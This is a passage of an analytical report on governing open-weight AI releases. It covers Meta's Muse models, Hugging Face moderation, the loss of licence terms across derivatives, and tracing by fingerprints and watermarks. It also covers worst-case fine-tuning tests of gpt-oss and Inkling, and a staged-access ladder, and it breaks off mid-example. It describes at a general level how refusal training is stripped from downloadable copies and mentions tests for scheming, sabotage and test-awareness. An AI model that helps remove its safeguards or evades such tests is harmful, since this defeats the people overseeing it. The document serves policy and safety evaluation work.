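Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters trained on Muse Spark's outputs. It can run on a single graphics card. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard one for open-source software and has no acceptable-use policy. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the licence a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. It is certainly simpler for developers, but it doesn't give Meta the legal leverage over careless companies that the Llama licences did.

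The launch text, as IT-Online printed it, states that Muse Glimmer was evaluated under the framework's standards and assessed for open-weight release in all relevant categories. According to the more modest model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta considered the model too weak to count as frontier AI under the framework but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". Meta rated the risks from chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control as moderate or lower, but ran dedicated tests only for chemistry and biology. It inferred the other two ratings from those of Muse Spark, a stronger model.

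That inference is probably sound for the models as trained, since a weaker model should be less dangerous, but it is less certain for modified copies. Muse Spark was a hosted model, and version 2 calls for extra fine-tuning tests only when Meta plans to release weights or let users fine-tune. Meta's rating of the hosted model may therefore not cover everything people could do with the downloadable one.

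Meta also supported its biological rating by comparing Muse Glimmer with other open-weight models. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six knowledge and laboratory tests, though one result was close, at 80.2% to 81.9%. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to create new threats. This is the release-by-release comparison that worries Bengio and colleagues. Version 2 itself has a firmer baseline, as it covers outcomes that nobody could achieve today without general-purpose AI. Meta also ran a further test on the obstacles that would stop a real attacker, which again gave a rating of moderate or lower.

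### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October, Meta followed the small Muse Glimmer with a far larger open model, publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and needs two high-end Apple desktop computers to run at home, so fewer people can use it than could use Muse Glimmer. Meta explained in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that the release supported further fine-tuning. Developers need this to adapt the model, but fine-tuning can also undo the safety training.

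Meta wrote that the model had met its framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. It would have been better to publish the full report first, because nobody can reverse the release. Meta also called the rules a "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that does not appear in version 2. This may only be a new name, but it leaves outsiders unsure whether Meta applied the April text.

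Meta again uses its own licence, which limits commercial use, although many developers can use the model for free. The smaller model therefore has the less restrictive licence. This could be a safety measure, or Meta could be hoping to earn money from the larger one.

Meta's strongest models remain closed. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it introduced a more capable series through its API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). In September it had declined to say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, the successor to the version it later opened (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Meta now seems to open older or smaller models and keep the newest ones closed. This is a little like a staged release, since Meta gains some experience of misuse from the hosted version before it releases the weights, but it has not committed to a schedule.

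### Safety reasons and business reasons

According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Only the security reason concerns safety, and he did not say how important it was.

Meta rated the original Muse Spark moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control, a level at which its framework allows deployment without special safeguards. Meta's published policy therefore gave little reason to withhold the weights over those two risks, unless fine-tuning tests would have raised the ratings. Biological risk is a more plausible explanation. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has a section on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and Meta did not simply carry Muse Spark's rating in that field over to Muse Glimmer.

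Meta also had a clear business reason. *Life After Llama*, an analysis published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, who would pay for API access. A company that sells access has less reason to give away the weights of its best model.

Business reasons also help explain why Meta returned to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites the rising cost of running AI models and companies' desire to control their own. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away models that its rivals need to sell. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) adds competition with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Openly licensed models can also be exempt from some European documentation duties,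 unless they pose systemic risks.

Zuckerberg also makes a safety argument for openness. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg has also suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. This is a serious argument, but it would also apply to Muse Wonder, which Meta has kept closed.

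The timing of Muse Spark Open suggests that Meta put strategy ahead of safety results. Meta announced in August that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, two months before it published the safety results for the open version. It may already have had unpublished results that justified the promise. But if the tests had gone badly, Meta would have had to withdraw a public commitment that its chief executive had tied to American leadership in AI.

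## Hugging Face and other hosts: what can be monitored after release

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from a hosting platform rather than from its developer. On Hugging Face, the largest platform, more than 18 million people share more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Alibaba's ModelScope serves a similar purpose in China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported.

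A platform that stores weights can delete them, restrict who downloads them and set rules for uploads, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access can see prompts and close accounts, though some do not want to. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company that commissioned a model with its refusals removed and now sells access to it.

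### What Hugging Face can do

Hugging Face leaves most decisions about access to whoever uploads a model. Anyone can download a new model unless the uploader turns on access requests. Hugging Face approves these requests automatically by default, so applicants get the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. An uploader who wants more control can approve people one by one, revoke access later and download a list of everyone admitted, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

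Hugging Face's content rules apply to every uploader. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, they ban all sexual material involving minors, among other things, and allow the company to remove uploads and suspend accounts. A partner company scans models for malicious code, which protects people from attacks hidden in a file but does not test what the model can do. Users can report a repository, the page that holds a model's files. A report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page.

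In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms in response to the regulator's compliance concerns. Uploaders must now take steps to stop people using their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, eSafety can take enforcement action.

ModelScope also stores the files people download from it, so it can delete or restrict them, as Hugging Face can. There is much less public evidence about how it uses that power, because the large studies of derivatives cover only Hugging Face.

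### What it does in practice

Hugging Face has not enforced its rules consistently. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Their purpose was clear from their file names, so finding them took no technical analysis. Earlier, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but not those that imitated Joe Biden.

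In July 2026 the research organisation AI Forensics published an investigation of Spaces, applications that run models on Hugging Face's site. Almost three quarters of the requests in the biggest Spaces were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to sexualise a person, according to MLex (2026). Seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nude images without users having to bypass a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The European Commission said it was examining the findings. This misuse is more troubling than the storage of prohibited files, because Hugging Face could screen requests to applications on its own site, much as the provider of a hosted model does.

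Strict enforcement on one platform can also move models to another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised to save the models, and that July 404 Media found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's rules could change with its ownership. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia earns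 more when more people run models, so it has little commercial reason to make downloads harder.

### How use restrictions disappear

A platform can also help a developer's terms reach later users. On Hugging Face this happens mainly through model cards, pages where uploaders describe a model, its limits and its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) analyses 500 cards and argues that model cards need to work together with licences and acceptable-use policies. But when someone modifies a model and uploads the result, the new card shows the original restrictions only if that person repeats them.

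In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using the public records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face model repositories collected in October 2025. From the metadata, model cards and repository names, they identified 1,033,781 links between a parent model and its derivative. They checked a sample of 417 repositories against links extracted from the same records with GPT-5. About 94% of their links matched, and they had found about 94% of the GPT-5 links.

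They then used a program to search the licences for restrictions on harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. They found 1,916 original models with restrictions and 133,812 derivatives within ten steps of those models. Each step is one modification, so fine-tuning a Llama model is one step and compressing the result is a second.

The share of derivatives that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. A curve that starts at 100% and has this half-life follows the formula:

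share after *h* steps = 0.5^(*h*/1.31)

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The original terms may still be legally binding after they disappear from the page, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often public records were enough to determine which terms applied. They counted a model as undecidable if it had no usable licence information, if an ancestor had none, or if it combined models with conflicting terms and the conflict could not be resolved from the records.

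The "governance horizon" is the first step at which no more than 20% of derivatives are decidable. It came at step seven, where the share fell to 9% from 26% at step six. A horizon of seven steps makes the records seem better than they are, because only 38% of derivatives were decidable after one step. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon would be one step. The share rose above half at some points between steps two and four before falling again.

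Open sharing does not always lead to this. Xu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. On PyPI, average licence strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps and then roughly levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, while fine-tuning passes on a model's abilities without its licence. The comparison is loose because the PyPI measure covers duties to share code on the same terms, not bans on harmful use.

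The study also simulated two rules a platform could impose on models that lack terms. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, every model the rule covers must have terms, and the platform treats a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had any.

| Share of models with missing terms that the rule reaches | Average horizon with inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory terms |
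|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |

Having models inherit terms from their ancestors achieves little because many have no ancestor with stated terms. Mandatory terms do better, partly by definition, because the platform assigns restrictions to models whose makers never chose any. An auditor could then see which terms apply, but someone misusing the model could still ignore them.

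### Copies with the safeguards removed

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. It found 12,182 repositories, well under 1% of the models on the platform: 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies (smaller files that run on ordinary computers) and 547 merged models.

This is the best count available, but it is approximate. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. Several repositories can hold the same weights, which inflates the total. The search also relied largely on keywords, so it will miss copies with innocuous names. 10a Labs cites earlier counts of 8,608 and about 11,000 models.

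Uploads of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after new software automated most of the work in late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but ready-made copies make the skill unnecessary.

More than 1,000 accounts made the originals, and most made only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. A platform could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few redistributors than by pursuing the original makers. The effect might not last, since compressing a model is routine and others could take over. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies remain.

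10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malware. The others could have legitimate uses. The application descriptions gave more detail about how people use the models than the model pages did, so monitoring only the platforms that store weights would miss useful evidence.

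### Stable Diffusion 1.5: the limit of takedown

The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was public for almost two years before its main copy was taken down. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. David Thiel, who wrote the report, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the older version of the model for download, according to Fortune (2023).

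The model remained easily accessible on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, as The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reported. It was removed by Runway, the company that had uploaded it, rather than by Hugging Face. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained.

A Hugging Face user posted that the repository was gone and advised others to use a different one. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model still circulated widely. The takedown removed the best-known source and made the model a little harder to find. It might have achieved more if it had happened soon after release, when fewer people had copies.

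### Tracing a copy to its source

To remove copies of a model, a platform has to recognise them, even when uploaders have renamed them and not listed the parent model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires a tracing method to identify a derivative even after someone has modified it, and not to link independently trained models.

One approach compares the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes only part of a model's behaviour. The test works as follows:

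1. Choose a suspected parent and several unrelated models as controls.
2. Give the same prompts to all of them and to the model under investigation.
3. Count how often that model's output matches the output of each of the others.
4. Test whether it matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches the closest control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model matches its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 450. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the model is probably related to its suspected parent. If the figures were 460 and 450, the test would be inconclusive.

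This test needs only the model's answers, so a developer can use it to investigate a company that sells access to a renamed derivative. It becomes less reliable after heavy retraining, and the investigator has to guess which parent model to compare it with. Unrelated models can also resemble each other if their developers used similar methods. *Stemma* (2026) tests a newer method on 56 models chosen to include such lookalikes, merged models, and models trained on another model's outputs.

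A second approach compares the weights directly. The investigator takes measurements of each model's weights that should change little when someone modifies the model, and checks how similar these "fingerprints" are. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that needs no prompts or extra training, and reports that the fingerprints of related models are very similar and those of unrelated models are clearly different.

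Fingerprints do not help when a company offers a model only through an API, because investigators need the files. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), these methods are typically weak against merging and against distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another. Comparing very large models can also take a lot of computing power. But Hugging Face already has the files, so it could check uploads against popular base models and fill in some of the missing parent models. This would help the platform find copies of a model it had decided to remove, though it would not restore the developer's control.

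Watermarks trace a model's output instead. The provider of a hosted model can add a statistical pattern as the model chooses words. Someone running an open-weight model could skip that step, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights, as *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains. In one common design, the developer uses a secret key to mark about half of the possible words as favoured at each point and trains the model to choose them slightly more often. A detector with the key then counts the favoured words in a text.

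Suppose a 200-word text contains 120 favoured words, while ordinary texts of that length average 100. Only about three in 1,000 ordinary texts would contain 120 or more, so the count is strong evidence of a watermark. If fine-tuning weakened the pattern so that the model averaged 106, more than one in five ordinary texts would contain at least that many, and the detector would be of little use at this length.

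Current watermarks survive some changes to a model better than others. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that compression did them little harm, while how well they survived merging depended on the type of watermark. In the *OpenStamp* (2026) tests, further fine-tuning weakened every watermark, including the one the paper proposes, though that one remained the easiest to detect. Watermarks can still help platforms label machine-written text from unmodified models and from people who don't try to remove them. They cannot identify the person who used the model, and a developer cannot add one to copies already downloaded.

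### Gaps in monitoring

Tracing a model does not show whether it is causing harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined this wider problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review. *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (Spoiled Lunch, 2026) lists the report's six monitoring areas as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. NIST describes the field as fragmented and reports repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

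AI 800-4 covers deployed AI in general, but the monitoring gaps it identifies are wider for open-weight models because the evidence is scattered. The operator running the model has any usage logs, the hosting platform has download counts and user reports, and the developer may have neither. Large-scale impacts are especially hard to detect because each operator sees only its own users. Even when an operator reports an incident, incomplete model cards may prevent anyone from tracing it to the original model and warning users of related copies.

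### Should hosts check identities?

Platforms could learn more about who has a model by verifying the people who download it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter release conditions for more capable models. It says some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, and compares this to restricted medical databases. An email address is easy to create, but a verified identity gives investigators a lead and may deter people who do not want their name attached to a download.

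The main objection is that people can get the weights elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, and contrasts them with centrifuges, physical equipment that governments can track. It favours legal responsibility for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially, and controls on computing hardware with safeguards against political repression.

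Hugging Face already has a small example of this problem. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a discussion on the platform's user forum, someone waiting for access to Meta's gated Llama models learned that another account offered ungated copies. Identity checks that applied only to the original repository would be just as easy to avoid. They could also exclude researchers who have no institution to vouch for them or who have good reasons not to give their names.

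The objection is strongest for models that people have already copied widely. For a new and unusually dangerous model, verifying downloaders could delay the first uncontrolled copy, though LLaMA leaked only about a week after its gated release. Verifying the accounts that upload and redistribute models would affect far fewer people than verifying everyone who downloads them, and would make it harder for a banned redistributor to return under another name.

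Identity checks make more sense at companies that run large open-weight models for customers. Those customers never receive the weights, so closing an account cuts off their access through that company. Many people cannot afford the hardware to run the largest models themselves, which gives these companies some control. That control lasts only until a competitor offers the same model without checks, or until people can run an equally capable one at home.

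## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing with the safeguards removed

Before publishing an open-weight model, developers usually test how often it refuses harmful requests. These tests don't measure what an altered copy could do, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Refusals can make test results a misleading measure of what a model knows. OpenAI has a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The published version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because OpenAI had trained it to refuse, not because it didn't know the answers. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts.

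The problem also grows after release, as people modify already modified copies and the models in circulation drift further from the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that derivatives of a model that passed its tests can fail those same tests, and that nothing ensures anyone tests the derivatives before people use them.

Users can undo an open-weight model's refusal training, so in worst-case testing the developer acts as the attacker on a private copy before release. If the most harm that copy could help someone do is tolerable, losing the refusal training matters much less.

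### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, almost six years after it finished releasing GPT-2. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on the larger model because it was more capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The threshold that mattered for gpt-oss is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

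Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget (in US dollars), who could retrain an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch. To simulate what such an attacker might do, OpenAI used its most effective training methods to remove gpt-oss's refusals and train separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It did not release the altered versions.

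The study compared them with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so it served as a rough safety limit. The open-weight models showed what an attacker could already download. OpenAI did not retrain them, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to the other open-weight models, than it was.

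### What the altered model could do

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The expert scores in this table come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
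| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a consensus of experts | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower | Lower | Significantly better |

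The altered model was strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored below o3 on three of the four tests. Wallace and colleagues used a version from shortly before the release. In the model card's figures for the final version, o3 comes first on the practical-knowledge test as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. In its wider assessment, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. Overall, then, gpt-oss did stay below o3, but the gap was small and did not appear on every set of tests.

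The hacking results were more reassuring at the time. OpenAI used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately insecure program to retrieve hidden text. On the professional-level exercises, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five small simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

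Extra training made little difference to hacking performance. The published model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

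### How reassuring is "below o3"?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. How reassuring this is depends largely on how far o3 was from the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and took part in the outside review, describes o3 as close to High. On OpenAI's four biology evaluations, o3 had beaten the expert scores on all but the one that tested finding errors in published procedures. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High in biology.

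The tests may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that an attacker might try to restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some of the scores are uncertain by several percentage points.

These weaknesses are hard to avoid because testers can measure only the worst case they manage to produce. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also quotes Anthropic's warning that clearly ruling out its next danger level may soon be difficult or impossible.

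The result also depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Zhang complains that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was fairly explicit by this standard. Its limit for biology concerns novices, but its simulated attacker was skilled and well funded, so Wallace and colleagues treat the result as an upper estimate of the help a novice could get. That seems right to me as a precaution, since a novice can download a derivative made by someone more skilled.

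OpenAI's study did not cover even better-equipped developers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. The results provide little evidence about how dangerous such a model could be.

### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It gave them an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training and tests, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they considered urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

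Some of the changes made the tests more convincing. OpenAI added the test with unpublished laboratory procedures, whose answers a model could not have found online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, which is essential in this kind of study. But it did not rerun all the tests with stronger supporting software, because it expected little gain.

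The review was narrow. According to METR, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study.

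METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counts five of the urgent ones as done and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for what makes a model High, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them.

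This is the largest gap in the review. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far either model was from the limit. A developer that publishes its thresholds before testing is much less free to reinterpret an awkward result. METR would accept regular updates to the thresholds as new tests appear, as long as the public or outside reviewers see them before the developer uses them.

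### Most developers test less

OpenAI's study was unusual, despite its limits. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for hosted models, which do not account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and compare them with what developers do.

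Their review covers 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Some developers may test more than they disclose, but the public cannot rely on undisclosed tests.

Commercial incentives probably explain some of this. Casper and colleagues note that private companies currently have limited reasons to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, and the same is largely true of worst-case testing. The testing takes money and time, and a bad result could stop a launch, while a company that skips it can still release its model. A few other companies have adopted some form of it. DeepSeek has tested models without their guardrails, and Meta promised in its 2026 framework to do extra fine-tuning before it releases weights.

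### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, after the period that Paskov and colleagues reviewed. The lab's head, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Even a compressed copy needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so few people can run it at home. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

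Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model when it came out. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows it behind GLM-5.2 on most tests of ability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. The company therefore concentrated on marginal risk. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio abilities, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

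The internal tests covered three areas:

- weapons-related science (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and hacking, including whether the model could apply what it knew in realistic settings
- a broad range of misuse, from direct requests for harmful content to harmful tasks carried out with tools
- harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with an innocent prompt that looked similar

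The pairs in the last set matter because a model could score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything. Thinking Machines found that Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models in all three areas.

Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, meaning breaches of the company's rules for the model |
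| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons-related science and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and whether the model can tell that someone is testing it |

Thinking Machines reports that none of the tests found abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were relevant, the tests did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

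As published, Inkling resisted misuse fairly well. It scored 78% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, which was the best result among the six open-weight models in the company's comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%, and the hosted model Claude Fable 5 scored 96%. Inkling's score applies only to the published version, with its refusals intact.

Thinking Machines therefore trained variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and gave them its tests on weapons-related science and hacking. The variants provided no new help and remained comparable to other open-weight models. From these and other results, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

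### How the evidence compares with OpenAI's

The compliance-tuned variants seem to be a milder test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training them to stop refusing but not training them to get better at biology or hacking, which is the other half of worst-case testing. This may not matter much in biology, where Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and better use of a web browser. It matters more in any field where specialised training would add a lot, and Thinking Machines has not published results that would show whether such a field exists.

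Thinking Machines also gives no scores for the altered variants or for its tests of dangerous abilities. It says only that the results were "in line with" or "comparable to" those of other models, without saying how close they were or which models scored higher. The outside testers' findings appear only in the company's summary. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

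According to the model card, Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or made indirectly. The company advises developers to add a guard model such as Llama Guard.

### A ladder of access

Thinking Machines does not think that a finding of low marginal risk will always be available. As its models approach the frontier, it expects to need a more gradual way of releasing them. It proposes a ladder on which outsiders get more access at each step:

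1. **Limited API access.** A small group, such as defenders of important software, uses the model early to find and fix weaknesses.
2. **Monitored general access.** The public uses the hosted model while the company watches for patterns of misuse.
3. **Hosted fine-tuning.** Users train their own versions on the provider's servers, but do not get the weights.
4. **Open weights.** Anyone can download the model.

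The model stays the same while access widens, unlike in the GPT-2 release, so evidence from one step is more relevant to the next. The provider can also reverse every step except the last.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting step because it exposes part of the risk that ordinary API access hides. Customers can change the model's behaviour substantially, in helpful or harmful ways, and the provider can see what they do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* points out that if someone uses the service to remove safeguards, the provider can detect it and cut off access. Thinking Machines has a business interest in this step because it runs Tinker, a fine-tuning service. That is a reason to want an outside view of when a model should leave this step, though it doesn't make the step a bad idea.

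The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, so some models may never reach the top step. It could also hold a model on a lower step until defences improve, then move it up without changing it. But a long delay makes release less useful, because AI advances quickly and defenders gain little from studying an outdated model.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet worked out the most important details: what evidence should justify moving up, how much uncertainty to accept, what should make it pause, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework with access criteria and conditions for stopping. Until then, the company decides for itself what the evidence supports, and a company eager to release a model could move up the whole ladder in a week without breaking its own rule.

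Inkling does not test the ladder either, because the public seems to have received hosted fine-tuning and the downloadable weights at the same time. Its model card lists both and gives a single release date. That is consistent with the company's view that Inkling added little risk. The company's next models may be different, and Axios notes that opening Inkling does not commit the company to opening them.

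### Can small risks add up?

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, described a high-level consensus in favor of judging the risks of openness this way. But OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would cross an absolute limit, while Thinking Machines gave much less weight to such a limit. A purely relative test allows small risks to build up, a problem that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

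A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a test measures dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100. The best open-weight model scores 40, and everyone agrees that publishing a model with a score of 60 or more would be unacceptable. Each developer publishes only if its model scores at most 3 points above the best one already available. The next seven releases could then score:

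43, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58, 61.

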